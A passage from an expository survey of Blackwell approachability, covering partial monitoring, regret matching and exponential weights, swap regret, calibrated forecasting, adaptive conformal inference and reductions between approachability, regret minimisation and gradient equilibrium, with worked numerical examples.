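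The opponent cannot exclude the target, which contains 0, because the player can alternate between long blocks of Top and long blocks of Bottom. If each block is 99 times as long as all the earlier rounds together, the average is at least −0.01 at the end of a Top block, since payoffs from Top are never negative, and at most 0.01 at the end of a Bottom block, since payoffs from Bottom are never positive. Between those times, the average must come within about 0.01 of 0. With blocks that grow faster and faster, it comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often.

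Perchet points out that in Blackwell's example the player knows in which rounds the average is near the target, but here the player knows only that such rounds occur.

Two other results that hold when the player sees the payoffs fail in this example. The first is that a convex set is approachable if every halfspace containing it is. Here every halfspace that contains the interval is approachable, since constant Top keeps the average at or above 0 and constant Bottom keeps it at or below 0, but the interval is not. The second is Vieille's theorem that every set is either weakly approachable or weakly excludable. The interval is not weakly approachable, by the argument above, and it is not weakly excludable either.

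To see why, consider a game of 2n rounds. The player uses Top for the first n rounds, so the average a of the first half lies between 0 and 1. The player cannot see a, but can guess it by picking one of the numbers 0.1, 0.2, …, 1 at random. In the second half the player chooses Bottom with probability equal to the guess g. The average of the second half then lies between about −g and 1 − g, whatever the opponent does. With probability at least 1/10, g is the smallest of the ten numbers that is at least a, and the overall average then lies between about −0.05 and ½. So no opponent can keep the average more than about 0.05 from the target with probability above 9/10. A finer grid can reduce 0.05 to any smaller positive number, and for each grid the probability of success stays above a fixed positive level however long the game is. Perchet extends the result to the single point {0} by adding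 more stages of guessing.

The opponent can still make the *expected* distance large by tossing a coin once and then either always playing Left or always playing Right, depending on the result. The expected distance from the interval is then at least ¼ for every p. This does not exclude the interval, because the distance can be 0 half the time. For example, a player who always uses Top gets an average of 0 whenever the coin selects Left.

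Perchet finds the exact condition for approaching a closed convex set under partial monitoring. The flag of an opponent's mixed action is the collection of signal distributions it produces, one for each action of the player. The player can never distinguish two mixed actions with the same flag. The set is approachable exactly when, for every possible flag, the player has a mixed action that puts the expected payoff in the set against every mixed action with that flag. If the player sees the opponent's actions, each flag belongs to only one mixed action, and the condition is the response test. If the player receives no signals, there is only one flag, and the set must be forceable, which agrees with Katz's theorem.

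Perchet and Quincampoix recover an either-or theorem by redefining the target. They replace the vector payoff with a record of the player's mixed action and the signals, and ask whether the player can steer the long-run distribution of these records into a closed set of distributions. Every such set is either weakly approachable or weakly excludable. In the example above, the player can infer from the record only that the average payoff lies between p − 1 and p. This interval has length 1, so it never fits inside the target from 0 to ½, and the player can never be certain of having reached the target.

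## Turning a goal into a target set: regret and calibration

The sections above took the target set as given. In the best-known uses of the theory, we start instead with a goal such as doing as well as the best fixed action or issuing reliable forecasts. We then have to choose vector payoffs and a target set that express that goal.

### Regret as a vector payoff

Suppose a player repeatedly chooses among n actions. In round t, action i has a utility g_t,i between 0 and 1, which the opponent sets. After choosing, the player sees the utilities of all n actions. The player cannot aim for a fixed total, because, as Perchet points out, the opponent might make every utility 0. In 1957 James Hannan proposed a relative standard instead, which compares the player's utility with that of each action played in every round. The average regret against action i after T rounds is

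(1/T) · Σ_t (g_t,i − ⟨g_t, x_t⟩),

where ⟨g_t, x_t⟩ is the expected utility of the mixed action x_t. The player wants every average regret to end up at or below 0. We only need to look at the n unmixed actions, since the regret against a mixed action is a weighted average of the regrets against its components.

The regrets of a single round form a vector payoff,

f(x, g) = g − ⟨g, x⟩ · (1, …, 1).

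The average payoff is then the vector of average regrets. The target is the negative orthant, the set of vectors with no positive coordinate. It is convex, and it passes the response test because a player who knows g can play the action with the highest utility, which leaves no coordinate of the payoff positive. By Blackwell's theorem the negative orthant is approachable, so the player can always bring the positive part of every average regret to zero in the long run. It is not forceable if n is at least 2, because the opponent can give utility 1 to an action that the player chooses with probability below 1 and utility 0 to the rest.

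Perchet credits Blackwell's second 1956 paper with first treating regret as an approachability problem, and also finds the idea at the end of Hannan's paper. Conversely, a regret-minimising algorithm can be used to approach a set.

### Regret matching

The greedy strategy is simple here. Let R be the vector of cumulative regrets, which is t times the average payoff, and let R⁺ be R with its negative coordinates replaced by 0. Projecting onto the negative orthant replaces the positive coordinates by 0, so the direction λ is proportional to R⁺ and the halfspace to force is ⟨R⁺, z⟩ ≤ 0.

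Write s for the sum of the coordinates of R⁺. For any mixed action x and any utilities g,

⟨R⁺, f(x, g)⟩ = ⟨R⁺, g⟩ − s · ⟨g, x⟩ = s · ⟨g, R⁺/s − x⟩.

If x = R⁺/s, this is 0 for every g. The player therefore plays each action with probability proportional to its positive cumulative regret, and does not need to solve a linear programme. No other x forces the halfspace, because any other x gives some action less probability than its share in R⁺/s, and the opponent can then make the expression positive by setting that action's utility to 1 and the others to 0.

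This rule is regret matching, which Hart and Mas-Colell introduced in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000), along with a related procedure described below. If no regret is positive, the average payoff is already in the target set and the player may play any action.

Suppose the cumulative regrets are (4, −1, 2). The positive part is (4, 0, 2), so the mix is (2/3, 0, 1/3). If the utilities in the next round are (0, 1, 1), the player's expected utility is 1/3 and the new regret vector is (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). Its inner product with (4, 0, 2) is −4/3 + 4/3 = 0, as it must be. The cumulative regrets become (11/3, −1/3, 8/3), and the next mix is about (0.58, 0, 0.42). If the player had instead put all the probability on the first action because its regret was largest, the new regret vector would have been (0, 1, 1). Its inner product with (4, 0, 2) is 2, so it lies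 outside the halfspace.

Hart and Mas-Colell (1999), in *A General Class of Adaptive Strategies*, call such play "better" rather than "best". If the player had used the mix (2/3, 0, 1/3) in every earlier round, they would have earned (2/3)·4 + (1/3)·2 = 10/3 more than they did, whereas the first action alone would have earned them 4 more.

### How fast the regret falls

We can run the distance recursion directly on the cumulative regrets. Let r be the regret vector of the next round. The positive part of R + r is, coordinate by coordinate, no larger than the absolute value of R⁺ + r, so

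‖(R + r)⁺‖² ≤ ‖R⁺ + r‖² = ‖R⁺‖² + 2⟨R⁺, r⟩ + ‖r‖².

Regret matching makes the middle term 0. Each coordinate of r lies between −1 and 1, so the last term is at most n. After T rounds ‖R⁺‖² is at most nT, and the largest cumulative regret is at most √(nT). The average regret against any action is therefore at most

√(n/T).

With 3 actions and 10,000 rounds, this is 0.017. In the example, ‖R⁺‖² goes from 20 to 20.56, while the inequality gives an upper bound of 21. The difference is 4/9, the square of the second action's gain of 2/3, which is not included in ‖R⁺‖² because that action's regret stayed negative.

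The same bound holds for the expected largest regret if the player draws an action from the mix and the opponent chooses the utilities without seeing the draw.

The factor √n comes from using Euclidean distance, which combines all n positive regrets, although the player cares only about the largest. If 100 actions each have an average regret of 0.01, the average payoff is 0.1 from the target. One round can also raise all but one of the n cumulative regrets by 1, which increases the squared length by as much as n − 1 but the largest regret by at most 1.

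Exponential weights, also known as Hedge, avoids this cost by tracking a smooth stand-in for the largest regret. The player chooses action i with probability proportional to exp(ηR_i), for some η > 0, and the stand-in is

(1/η) · ln(exp(ηR₁) + … + exp(ηR_n)).

It is never below the largest regret. It starts at (ln n)/η and rises by at most η/8 per round, however many actions there are. After T rounds the largest cumulative regret is at most (ln n)/η + ηT/8. The best choice of η makes the average regret at most √(ln n/(2T)). For 10,000 rounds the two guarantees are:

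| Number of actions | Regret matching | Exponential weights |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 0.316 | 0.019 |

These are worst-case guarantees, and the ranking can differ in practice. Kroer places regret matching in the slower group by its bound, but says that Blackwell's framework leads to one of the fastest practical methods for solving games. Kroer singles out the variant regret matching⁺ for its practical value. After every round, it stores 0 in place of any negative cumulative regret. The bound is still √(n/T), because the derivation above uses only the positive part and the stored numbers are never below the true regrets. In the example, the player would store (4, 0, 2) and then (11/3, 2/3, 8/3). The second action would then get a probability of about 0.10, whereas ordinary regret matching would still give it probability 0.

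A theorem in the MIT notes links regret to solving games. If both players of a zero-sum game have average regrets of at most ε, then neither can gain more than 2ε by deviating when both play their average mixed actions. In a game with three actions on each side and payoffs between 0 and 1, 10,000 rounds of regret matching by both players bring 2ε down to 0.035.

### Regret for swapping one action for another

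A finer kind of regret measures, for each ordered pair of actions (j, k), how much the player would have gained by playing k in every round where they played j. The vector payoff has n(n−1) coordinates, one for each pair, and coordinate (j, k) is x_j(g_k − g_j). The target is again the negative orthant, and if g is known, playing the best action again puts the vector payoff in the target.

To find the forcing action, let λ_jk be the positive part of the cumulative regret for the pair. The player needs the sum of λ_jk · x_j · (g_k − g_j) over all pairs to be at most 0 for every g. Collecting the terms that multiply each g_k shows that the sum is always 0 if, for every action k,

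Σ_j x_j λ_jk = x_k Σ_j λ_kj.

If λ_jk is the rate at which probability moves from j to k, this equation makes the flow into each action equal to the flow out of it. A mix that satisfies it always exists. For example, with two actions, if the regret is 3 for not having replaced the first with the second and 1 for not having replaced the second with the first, the equation is 3x₁ = x₂, so the mix is (¼, ¾).

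Hart and Mas-Colell used this in their 2000 paper to reach correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a referee draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and tells each player only their own part, and no player can gain by disobeying. They proved that the frequencies of play converge to the set of correlated equilibria exactly when every player's pairwise regrets vanish. Their main procedure does not solve the equations. A player who last chose j switches to k with a probability proportional to the regret for that pair, and otherwise repeats j. This rule needs a longer proof, which they say the approachability argument inspired. The theorem also assumes that every player follows the rule, whereas the rule that solves the equations removes a player's own regrets however the others play.

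### Calibrated forecasts

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they announce a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other number they announce. Matching only the overall frequency of rain would be easy because, as Perchet notes, the forecaster could just predict yesterday's weather.

A forecaster who does not randomise can fail badly. If it rains exactly when the forecast is below ½, the forecasts are wrong by at least ½ on average. Foster and Vohra showed that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated against any sequence of weather. Foster (1999), in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, gives a short proof that expresses calibration as a target set.

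Foster divides the interval from 0 to 1 into m equal parts and lets the forecaster announce only their midpoints. With m = 5 the possible forecasts are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The forecaster wants the frequency of rain on the days with forecast i to lie in part i, between (i−1)/m and i/m. The payoff vector has 2m coordinates, a deficit and an excess for each forecast. On a day with forecast i, let j be 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. The two coordinates for that forecast are

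deficit = (i−1)/m − j, excess = j − i/m,

and all the others are 0. If the forecast is 0.5 and it rains, for example, the deficit is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 and the excess is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

In the average payoff, the deficit of forecast i is positive if it rained too rarely on days with that forecast, and the excess is positive if it rained too often. Both are weighted by the share of such days. The target is again the negative orthant. It passes the response test because a forecaster who knew the true chance of rain could announce the midpoint of the part that contains it.

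#### Checking the halfspace

The response test proves that a calibrated forecaster exists, but Foster checks the halfspaces directly, which also yields the forecasting rule. As with regret, only the positive coordinates of the average payoff matter. For a given forecast, the deficit and the excess add up to a number that is at most 0, so they cannot both be positive. The first forecast never has a positive deficit, since a frequency cannot be below 0, and the last never has a positive excess. There are two cases:

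1. Some forecast has neither a positive deficit nor a positive excess. The forecaster announces it. The next payoff changes only coordinates that have weight 0 in the halfspace, so the inner product is 0.
2. Every forecast has one or the other. The first then has an excess and the last has a deficit, so somewhere along the grid a forecast i−1 with an excess E is followed by a forecast i with a deficit D. The forecaster randomises between these two.

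In the second case, the boundary between the two parts is c = (i−1)/m. Announcing i−1 adds an excess of j − c, and announcing i adds a deficit of c − j, which is exactly the opposite. If the forecaster announces i−1 with probability w, the inner product with the positive part of the average is

(j − c) · (wE − (1−w)D).

With w = D/(D+E) this is 0 whether or not it rains, so the forecaster has forced the halfspace. (Foster's printed rule names forecasts i and i+1 instead, one step too high, but the proof uses i−1 and i.)

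For example, suppose that in 100 days the forecaster announced 0.3 on 20 days, 10 of them rainy, and 0.5 on 30 days, 9 of them rainy. It rained on half the days with forecast 0.3, so the excess for that forecast is E = (0.5 − 0.4) · 0.2 = 0.02. It rained on 30% of the days with forecast 0.5, so the deficit for that forecast is D = (0.4 − 0.3) · 0.3 = 0.03. If the other three forecasts are also off target, the forecaster announces 0.3 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4.

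The randomisation hides only which of two neighbouring forecasts the player will choose, such as 0.435 or 0.445 when m = 100. Nature can respond to the probabilities but not to the draw, so the strategy that defeated the forecaster who did not randomise no longer works.

#### How accurate the forecasts become

Foster measures the error as the average distance between each forecast and the frequency of rain on the days it was used, weighted by the number of those days. The error equals 1/(2m) plus the sum, over all forecasts, of the larger of the deficit and the excess. In the limit, no deficit or excess is positive, so the error is at most 1/(2m), or 0.1 with five forecasts.

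The recursion gives a rate as well. The squared length of a payoff is below 2, so the expected distance from the target after T days is at most √(2/T). At most m coordinates are positive, so they add up to at most √m times the distance, and the expected error is at most

1/(2m) + √(2m/T).

With m = 5 and 10,000 days, the bound is 0.13. A finer grid lowers the first term but raises the second, because it spreads the days over more forecasts. The best choice for 10,000 days is m = 17, which gives a bound of about 0.088. With the best m for each T, the bound shrinks like T^(−1/3).

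A forecaster can be calibrated while knowing little about the weather. If it rains on half of all days, always announcing 50% is enough. Perchet describes the existence of calibrated strategies as bad news for anyone trying to tell an expert from an ignorant forecaster, and as good news for a player trying to predict an opponent's long-run behaviour.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Conformal inference puts an interval around a prediction and sets its width from the sizes of past errors. Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the width each round so that the intervals contain the outcome often enough, even if the data change or an opponent picks them. *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (2025) models this as a repeated game with two-dimensional payoffs.

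Suppose the nine past errors were 1, 2, …, 9, and that no error can exceed 18. The player picks a miss level a from the grid 0, 0.1, …, 1. At level 0 the interval extends 18 on each side of the prediction, at level 0.1 it extends 9, at 0.2 it extends 8, and so on until it is empty at level 1. All that matters about an outcome is the lowest level b at which the interval misses it. An error of 8.5, for instance, has b = 0.2. The outcome falls outside the player's interval exactly when b ≤ a, so the game has finitely many actions on each side. The payoff is

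(1 if b ≤ a and 0 otherwise, the length of the interval).

If the player wants to miss at most a share α of the outcomes and keep the average length at most ℓ, the target is the rectangle [0, α] × [0, ℓ].

For α = 0.25, the smallest ℓ the player can force against every opponent is 27. A player who uses the full interval with probability 0.75 and the empty one with probability 0.25 misses a quarter of the time, and the average length is 0.75 · 36 = 27. This single mixed action forces the rectangle with ℓ = 27, although such intervals are useless as predictions. The player can't force a smaller ℓ because, if every error lies between 9 and 18, only the full interval contains the outcome, so the player has to use it at least 75% of the time.

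#### Shorter intervals against weaker opponents

Ordinary data are rarely that adversarial. If the past and new errors are exchangeable, meaning every ordering is equally likely, b is equally likely to be any of the ten levels from 0.1 to 1. The player can then use level 0.2 throughout, giving intervals of length 16 that miss 20% of the time.

The paper's strategy reaches this length without the player knowing that the data are exchangeable. It applies Bernstein, Mannor and Shimkin's method for exploiting weaker opponents, and it uses a calibrated forecaster. In each round, the forecaster outputs a probability distribution for b, and the player picks the highest level whose chance of a miss under that distribution is at most α.

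The long-run share of misses is then at most α against any opponent. For exchangeable data, the average length converges to that of the standard interval, which is 16 in the example. If the data are close enough to exchangeable, the limit is at most the length of the next wider interval, 18. This requires α to be at least the grid step, and the exact limit for exchangeable data requires α to lie between grid points. The worst-case guarantee is weaker, with ℓ = 36 instead of 27. The paper accepts this to keep the replies unmixed and the proofs simple.

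The original algorithm of Gibbs and Candès widens the interval after a miss and narrows it slightly after a success. It controls the share of misses for any data, with an error of order 1/T. But Zaffran and colleagues found that, in a slightly simplified setting with exchangeable data, its intervals are longer on average than the standard ones. According to the 2025 paper, no earlier strategy was known to both control the share of misses for any data and achieve the standard length for exchangeable data.

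The paper proves only limit results for the new strategy, with no rate of convergence. For forecasts of a quantity with ten possible values, calibration error may shrink only at the rate T^(−1/11). At that rate, ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.1 takes 10¹¹ rounds. The methods of Marinov and colleagues, described earlier, are faster because they don't use the calibrated forecaster. The best rate for controlling misses and length together is still unknown.

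## Other rules for choosing the halfspace

In each round, Blackwell's rule projects the average payoff onto the target set, then finds a mixed action that forces the halfspace at that projection. Either step can be slow. Projecting onto the convex hull of 10,000 points means solving a quadratic programme, although finding the hull's furthest point in a given direction takes only 10,000 inner products. Finding the mixed action means solving a linear programme with one variable per action, and a player whose actions are round trips through 20 cities has about 6 × 10¹⁶ actions. Later work replaces one or both steps.

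### Distance as a maximum over directions

The distance from a point φ to a closed convex set S can be written without a projection:

dist(φ, S) = max over ‖λ‖ ≤ 1 of ⟨λ, φ⟩ − σ_S(λ).

To see this, let ψ be the projection of φ onto S. Since ψ lies in S, σ_S(λ) is at least ⟨λ, ψ⟩, so the expression is at most ⟨λ, φ − ψ⟩, which is at most ‖φ − ψ‖. If φ is outside S and λ is the unit vector pointing from ψ to φ, both inequalities are equalities. If φ is in S, the maximum is 0, attained at λ = 0.

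When λ has length 1 and the expression is positive, it equals the distance from φ to the halfspace with direction λ that touches S. Blackwell's choice of halfspace maximizes this distance.

### Choosing the direction by regret minimisation

The formula turns the choice of halfspace into a problem of online convex optimisation. In such a problem, an algorithm picks a point of a convex set in each round, then sees a convex loss function and pays its value at that point. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed point. Here the points are the directions λ of length at most 1, and the loss function of round t is

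ℓ_t(λ) = σ_S(λ) − ⟨λ, f_t⟩,

where f_t is the vector payoff of that round. In each round the algorithm outputs λ_t, the player forces the halfspace ⟨λ_t, z⟩ ≤ σ_S(λ_t), and the resulting payoff determines the loss function that the algorithm sees.

Because the player forces the halfspace, ℓ_t(λ_t) is never negative. By the distance formula, T times the distance of φ_T from S equals the maximum over λ of −(ℓ₁(λ) + … + ℓ_T(λ)). Adding the nonnegative losses ℓ_t(λ_t) can only increase this, and the result is the regret. Therefore

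dist(φ_T, S) ≤ regret after T rounds / T.

Abernethy and colleagues proved this for cones, which are sets that contain all sums and nonnegative multiples of their points. For a cone, σ_S(λ) is 0 if ⟨λ, z⟩ ≤ 0 for every z in S and infinite otherwise, so the algorithm picks only directions where σ_S is 0, and the losses are linear. For other bounded convex targets, they add a coordinate equal to 1 to every payoff and every point of the target, then use the cone that the extended target generates. This multiplies the bound by up to 1 + ‖S‖, where ‖S‖ is the largest distance from the origin to a point of S, so the factor depends on where the origin is. For D it is at most 1.36, but adding (10, 10) to every payoff and to D raises it to about 15.5. Shimkin avoids the extra coordinate by using the support function directly, as in the derivation above.

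#### Gradient descent in place of the projection

One suitable algorithm is online gradient descent. Let s_t be a point of S furthest in the direction λ_t. The update is

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(f_t − s_t),

rescaled to length 1 if it is longer. The player never projects onto S and only has to maximise a linear function over it. If the algorithm starts from λ₁ = 0 with step size η = 1/(K√T), the standard analysis bounds its regret by 1/(2η) + ηTK²/2 = K√T. The distance after T rounds is then at most K/√T, as for Blackwell's rule, although the player has to know T in advance to set η.

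In the diagonal game with T = 100, the step size is 0.1. Suppose play begins with Top-Left and the opponent then plays Left and Right, as in the earlier example. At λ₁ = 0 every point of D is equally far, so we can take s₁ = (0, 0), which gives λ₂ = (0.1, 0). The player forces the halfspace with Bottom, and the opponent plays Left, so the payoff is (0, 0). The furthest point of D is now (¼, ¼), so λ₃ = (0.075, −0.025). The player chooses Bottom again and the opponent plays Right, so the payoff is (0, 1) and λ₄ = (0.05, 0.05). The fourth halfspace therefore has the direction (1, 1), the same as under Blackwell's rule, and the player mixes evenly.

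#### Which algorithm gives back Blackwell's rule

Follow-the-leader picks the λ with the smallest total loss so far. After t rounds, this λ maximises ⟨λ, φ_t⟩ − σ_S(λ) and is the unit vector from the projection to the average. *From Approachability Residuals to Anytime-Valid Evidence* (2026) summarises Shimkin's results, stating that follow-the-leader recovers Blackwell's projection direction.

The regret of follow-the-leader can be large even when the strategy does well. Suppose the player alone chooses the payoff, any number from −1 to 1, and the target is {0}. A player who chooses 1 when the average is 0 and −1 when it is positive keeps the average between 0 and 1/t after t rounds. But in every second round the direction is 1 and the payoff is −1, so the loss is 1. The average regret is about ½, so the regret bound does not show that the average payoff approaches 0.

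Adding a penalty (R/2)‖λ‖² to the total loss fixes the bound without changing the player's actions. The minimiser becomes (t/R)(φ_t − ψ_t), shortened to length 1 if necessary. The penalty changes only the length of λ, and the halfspace depends only on its direction. With R = K√T, the penalised algorithm has regret at most K√T, which again gives Blackwell's bound K/√T.

#### Guarantees that carry over

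The player can choose the halfspace with any low-regret algorithm. Lee and colleagues describe two kinds with stronger guarantees and transfer those guarantees to gradient equilibrium. "Optimistic" algorithms take a prediction m_t of each payoff, and their regret grows like the square root of the total squared prediction error. If the opponent is predictable, the average can approach the target faster than 1/√T. "Strongly adaptive" algorithms have low regret over every block of consecutive rounds. The derivation above holds for each block separately, so the average payoff of every long block is close to the target.

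Abernethy and colleagues also prove the converse, that an approachability algorithm can be used to minimise regret. The player chooses a point x from a bounded convex set 𝒦, the opponent chooses a vector c, and the player's loss is ⟨c, x⟩. The vector payoff is (⟨c, x⟩, −c), which has one more coordinate than x. The target contains every vector (z₀, z′) with z₀ + ⟨u, z′⟩ ≤ 0 for all u in 𝒦. The average payoff lies in the target exactly when no fixed u in 𝒦 would have given a smaller total loss than the player's choices. A player who knows c can reply with the x that minimises the loss, so the target passes the response test. The average regret is at most (1 + ‖𝒦‖) times the distance from the average payoff to the target.

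### Gradient equilibrium

In gradient equilibrium, an algorithm picks a point θ_t in each round and then receives a vector g_t, usually the gradient of a loss function at θ_t. The goal is to bring the average of these vectors to 0. For example, if θ_t is a temperature forecast and the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is the forecast minus the temperature. An average gradient of 0 then means that the forecasts are neither too high nor too low on average.

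Gradient descent with a constant step size η achieves this. Each step subtracts ηg_t from θ_t, so the average gradient over T rounds is (θ₁ − θ_{T+1})/(ηT), which tends to 0 as long as θ_t stays bounded. If temperatures lie between −20 and 40 degrees and η = 0.1, the forecasts stay in that range, so after 6,000 days the average error is at most 60/(0.1 · 6,000) = 0.1 degrees.

Lee and colleagues assume that the vector fields are "restorative", meaning that when θ is at least some distance h from the origin, −g does not point further out. Gradient equilibrium then becomes an approachability problem with payoff −g and target {0}. To force the halfspace in a direction u, the player picks θ in that direction at distance h or more. A player who does not know h can use the distance 2^t in round t. If h is 1,000, forcing can fail in at most 10 rounds, and a bounded number of failures only raises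 the constant in the bound.

For the converse, the gradient-equilibrium algorithm outputs a direction, the player forces the corresponding halfspace, and the algorithm receives −f_t as its gradient. Because the player forces the halfspace, the gradient field is restorative with h = 0. If the target is {0}, gradient descent with step size 1 outputs f₁ + … + f_t = tφ_t, which points in the same direction that Blackwell's strategy uses. For a cone, the player first projects the output onto the set of allowed directions and adds a correction to the gradient whenever the projection changes the output. Other targets need the lifting described above.

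Both conversions call the algorithm once per round and preserve its error rate up to a constant factor. With gradient descent, the average payoff's distance from a cone after T rounds is at most 3L/√T, where L bounds the length of the payoffs. The player can use any constant step size, without knowing L or T. The player must still be able to force halfspaces.

The equivalence is between algorithms. The two goals differ, since a sequence of points can have a vanishing average gradient and large regret, or the reverse. The proofs also differ in how they show that the average payoff is close to the target. A regret-minimising algorithm ensures that no direction separates the average payoff from the target by much, while a gradient-equilibrium algorithm produces corrections whose average is a point in the target close to the average payoff.

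Lee and colleagues show that any general method for turning regret minimisation into gradient equilibrium needs an extra dimension. In one dimension, gradient descent reaches gradient equilibrium at the rate 1/T, as in the temperature example, but no algorithm can guarantee average regret below order 1/√T.

### Other measures of distance

Euclidean distance is sometimes the wrong measure, as the factor √n in the bound for regret matching showed. In *A General Class of Adaptive Strategies*, Hart and Mas-Colell replace the distance with a general potential function P. Let Λ(φ) be the direction that a rule assigns to each average φ outside a convex approachable set S. They prove that the player approaches S by forcing the halfspace with direction Λ(φ_t) in each round, provided that

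1. Λ is continuous;
2. Λ is the gradient of a Lipschitz function P, up to a positive factor that may vary with φ;
3. ⟨Λ(φ), φ⟩ > σ_S(Λ(φ)), so that φ lies strictly outside the halfspace.

When the player forces the halfspace, the next payoff lies inside it while the average lies outside, so the average moves in a direction that lowers P. In Blackwell's rule, P is the distance to the target set.

The first condition rules out always playing the action with the largest regret, because Λ then jumps whenever a different action comes to have the largest regret. With two actions, an opponent can give utility 0 to the action the player is about to choose and 1 to the other. The player then earns nothing, while playing the better of the two actions in every round would earn at least ½ per round on average.

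Without the second condition, the average may stay away from the target. Suppose the target is {0}, the player picks a point x of the unit disc, and the opponent chooses whether the payoff is x or −x. Forcing the halfspace ⟨λ, z⟩ ≤ 0 requires an x at a right angle to λ, and suppose the player always picks one of length 1, as the rule allows. If λ points along the average, as Blackwell's does, the distance falls like 1/√t. If we turn λ by 45 degrees, conditions 1 and 3 still hold, but the opponent can always choose the sign for which the payoff makes a 45-degree angle with the average. The average then circles the origin at a distance of about 0.71. The turned directions have no potential, because P would have to keep rising all the way round the circle.

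One family of potentials for regret is the sum of the p-th powers of the positive regrets, with p > 1. The player chooses each action with probability proportional to its positive regret raised to the power p − 1. With cumulative regrets (4, −1, 2), p = 2, which is regret matching, gives the mix (⅔, 0, ⅓), while p = 3 gives (0.8, 0, 0.2). For p ≥ 2, the average regret after T rounds with n actions is at most √((p−1)/T) · n^(1/p). With 1,000 actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 0.316 for p = 2 and 0.059 for p = 2 ln n ≈ 13.8, compared with 0.019 for exponential weights.

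#### Calibration with a sum of absolute errors

The distance formula also holds for other norms if the directions range over a different set. If we measure distance by the sum of absolute differences, each coordinate of λ can be anything between −1 and 1. Abernethy and colleagues use this version for calibrated forecasts on the grid 0, 1/m, …, 1. Coordinate i of the payoff is the probability of announcing i/m, multiplied by (y − i/m), where the outcome y is 1 for rain and 0 otherwise. The target is the set of vectors whose coordinates have absolute values that sum to at most 1/(2m).

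The forcing action takes almost no computation. If λ₀ ≤ 0 the forecaster announces 0, and if λ_m ≥ 0 they announce 1. Otherwise a binary search finds neighbouring indices i and i + 1 with λ_i > 0 and λ_{i+1} ≤ 0, and the forecaster announces i/m or (i + 1)/m with probabilities proportional to 1/λ_i and 1/|λ_{i+1}|. With m = 10, λ₃ = 0.6 and λ₄ = −0.3, they announce 0.3 with probability ⅓ and 0.4 with probability ⅔. The inner product is then 0.02 whether or not it rains, which is below the limit of 0.05.

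Each payoff has at most two nonzero coordinates, so a gradient step changes at most two coordinates of λ. A round therefore takes time of order log m, whereas Abernethy and colleagues write that all earlier algorithms took time polynomial in m. The error beyond 1/(2m) is of order √(m/T), as it is with Foster's halfspaces and Euclidean distance.

### Aiming at a reply

*Response-Based Approachability and its Application to Generalized No-Regret Algorithms*, by Bernstein and Shimkin, needs neither a projection nor the support function. The player only has to know, for each mixed action y of the opponent, a reply that puts the payoff in S. They keep a list of target points s₁, s₂, … and let U be the sum of f_k − s_k over all past rounds. In round t, the player

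1. solves the scalar game with payoff ⟨U, f(x, y)⟩, in which the player minimises, and finds optimal actions x_t for the player and y* for the opponent;
2. plays x_t;
3. adds to the list the payoff s_t that the known reply to y* would give against y*.

The opponent does not have to play y*, which is only a guess. Let V be the value of the scalar game. The player's action ensures ⟨U, f_t⟩ ≤ V. Since y* is optimal for the opponent, every reply to it gives at least V, so ⟨U, s_t⟩ ≥ V. Hence ⟨U, f_t − s_t⟩ ≤ 0, and the squared length of U grows by at most K² per round. After t rounds, the average payoff is within K/√t of the average of s₁, …, s_t, which lies in S because S is convex.

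Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability*, compare the halfspaces that the two rules use. The boundary of Blackwell's halfspace is at σ_S(λ), where it touches the target. The boundary of the response-based halfspace is at V, the value of the scalar game. By the halfspace test, V ≤ σ_S(U), so in the same direction the response-based halfspace is at least as tight as Blackwell's. The linear programme from step 4 of Blackwell's rule also finds an action that forces the tighter halfspace. The more important difference is that U points from the average of the listed points to the average payoff, so it may differ from Blackwell's direction.

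Suppose the first round of the diagonal game is Top-Left and the first guess is an even mix, so that s₁ = (¼, ¼) and U = (¾, −¼). The scalar game has value 0, whereas σ_D(U) = ⅛, so only Bottom forces the tighter halfspace, while Blackwell's allows any probability p of Top up to 1/6. The optimal opponent action is Left and the reply to Left is Bottom, so s₂ = (0, 0). If the opponent plays Left in round 2, U does not change and s₃ is also (0, 0). If they then play Right in round 3, the average payoff is (⅓, ⅓). It is 0.354 from the average of the listed points, (1/12, 1/12), but only 0.118 from the nearest point of D. The listed points guarantee the worst-case rate, but the distance to their average can overstate the distance to the target.

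#### A target that is hard to project onto

Anagnostides and colleagues use the method to minimise linear swap regret. In each round t, the player picks a point p_t from a convex set 𝒫 in d dimensions, the opponent picks a vector ℓ_t, and the player loses ⟨ℓ_t, p_t⟩. The regret compares the player's total loss with the total if one fixed affine map from 𝒫 into itself had been applied to every p_t. This extends the regret for swapping one action for another.

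The vector payoff contains every product of a coordinate of ℓ and a coordinate of p, together with ℓ itself. The target is the convex hull of the payoffs for which p is a best reply to ℓ. The response-based strategy needs no further description of the target, and it can find a best reply by minimising a linear function over 𝒫. The usual approach instead runs a regret-minimising algorithm over the set of affine maps, which earlier work had shown to be intractable for general 𝒫.

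After a linear change of coordinates that suits the shape of 𝒫, the total linear swap regret over T rounds is at most of order d√T. The only earlier efficient algorithm for general convex sets had a bound of order d⁴√T. Up to constants, the new bound guarantees an average regret of ε after d²/ε² rounds, and the old one after d⁸/ε². The number of rounds falls by a factor of d⁶, although the paper's main text gives d⁵. The paper also constructs a set 𝒫 on which no player can do better than order d√T once T is at least of order d⁴. No efficient way is known to compute the change of coordinates if the player knows 𝒫 only through an algorithm for minimising linear functions over it, but the player has to compute it only once.

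The player can solve the scalar games approximately. If the player's actions are optimal up to a total gap of ε, with U divided by the number of rounds, the recursion gives a distance of at most 2B/√T + √ε, where B bounds the length of the payoffs. The paper prints ε instead of √ε, which is too small when ε is below 1. For the √ε term to fall as fast as the first term, ε has to shrink like 1/T, not like 1/√T as the paper suggests.

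### Forcing with approximate optimisation

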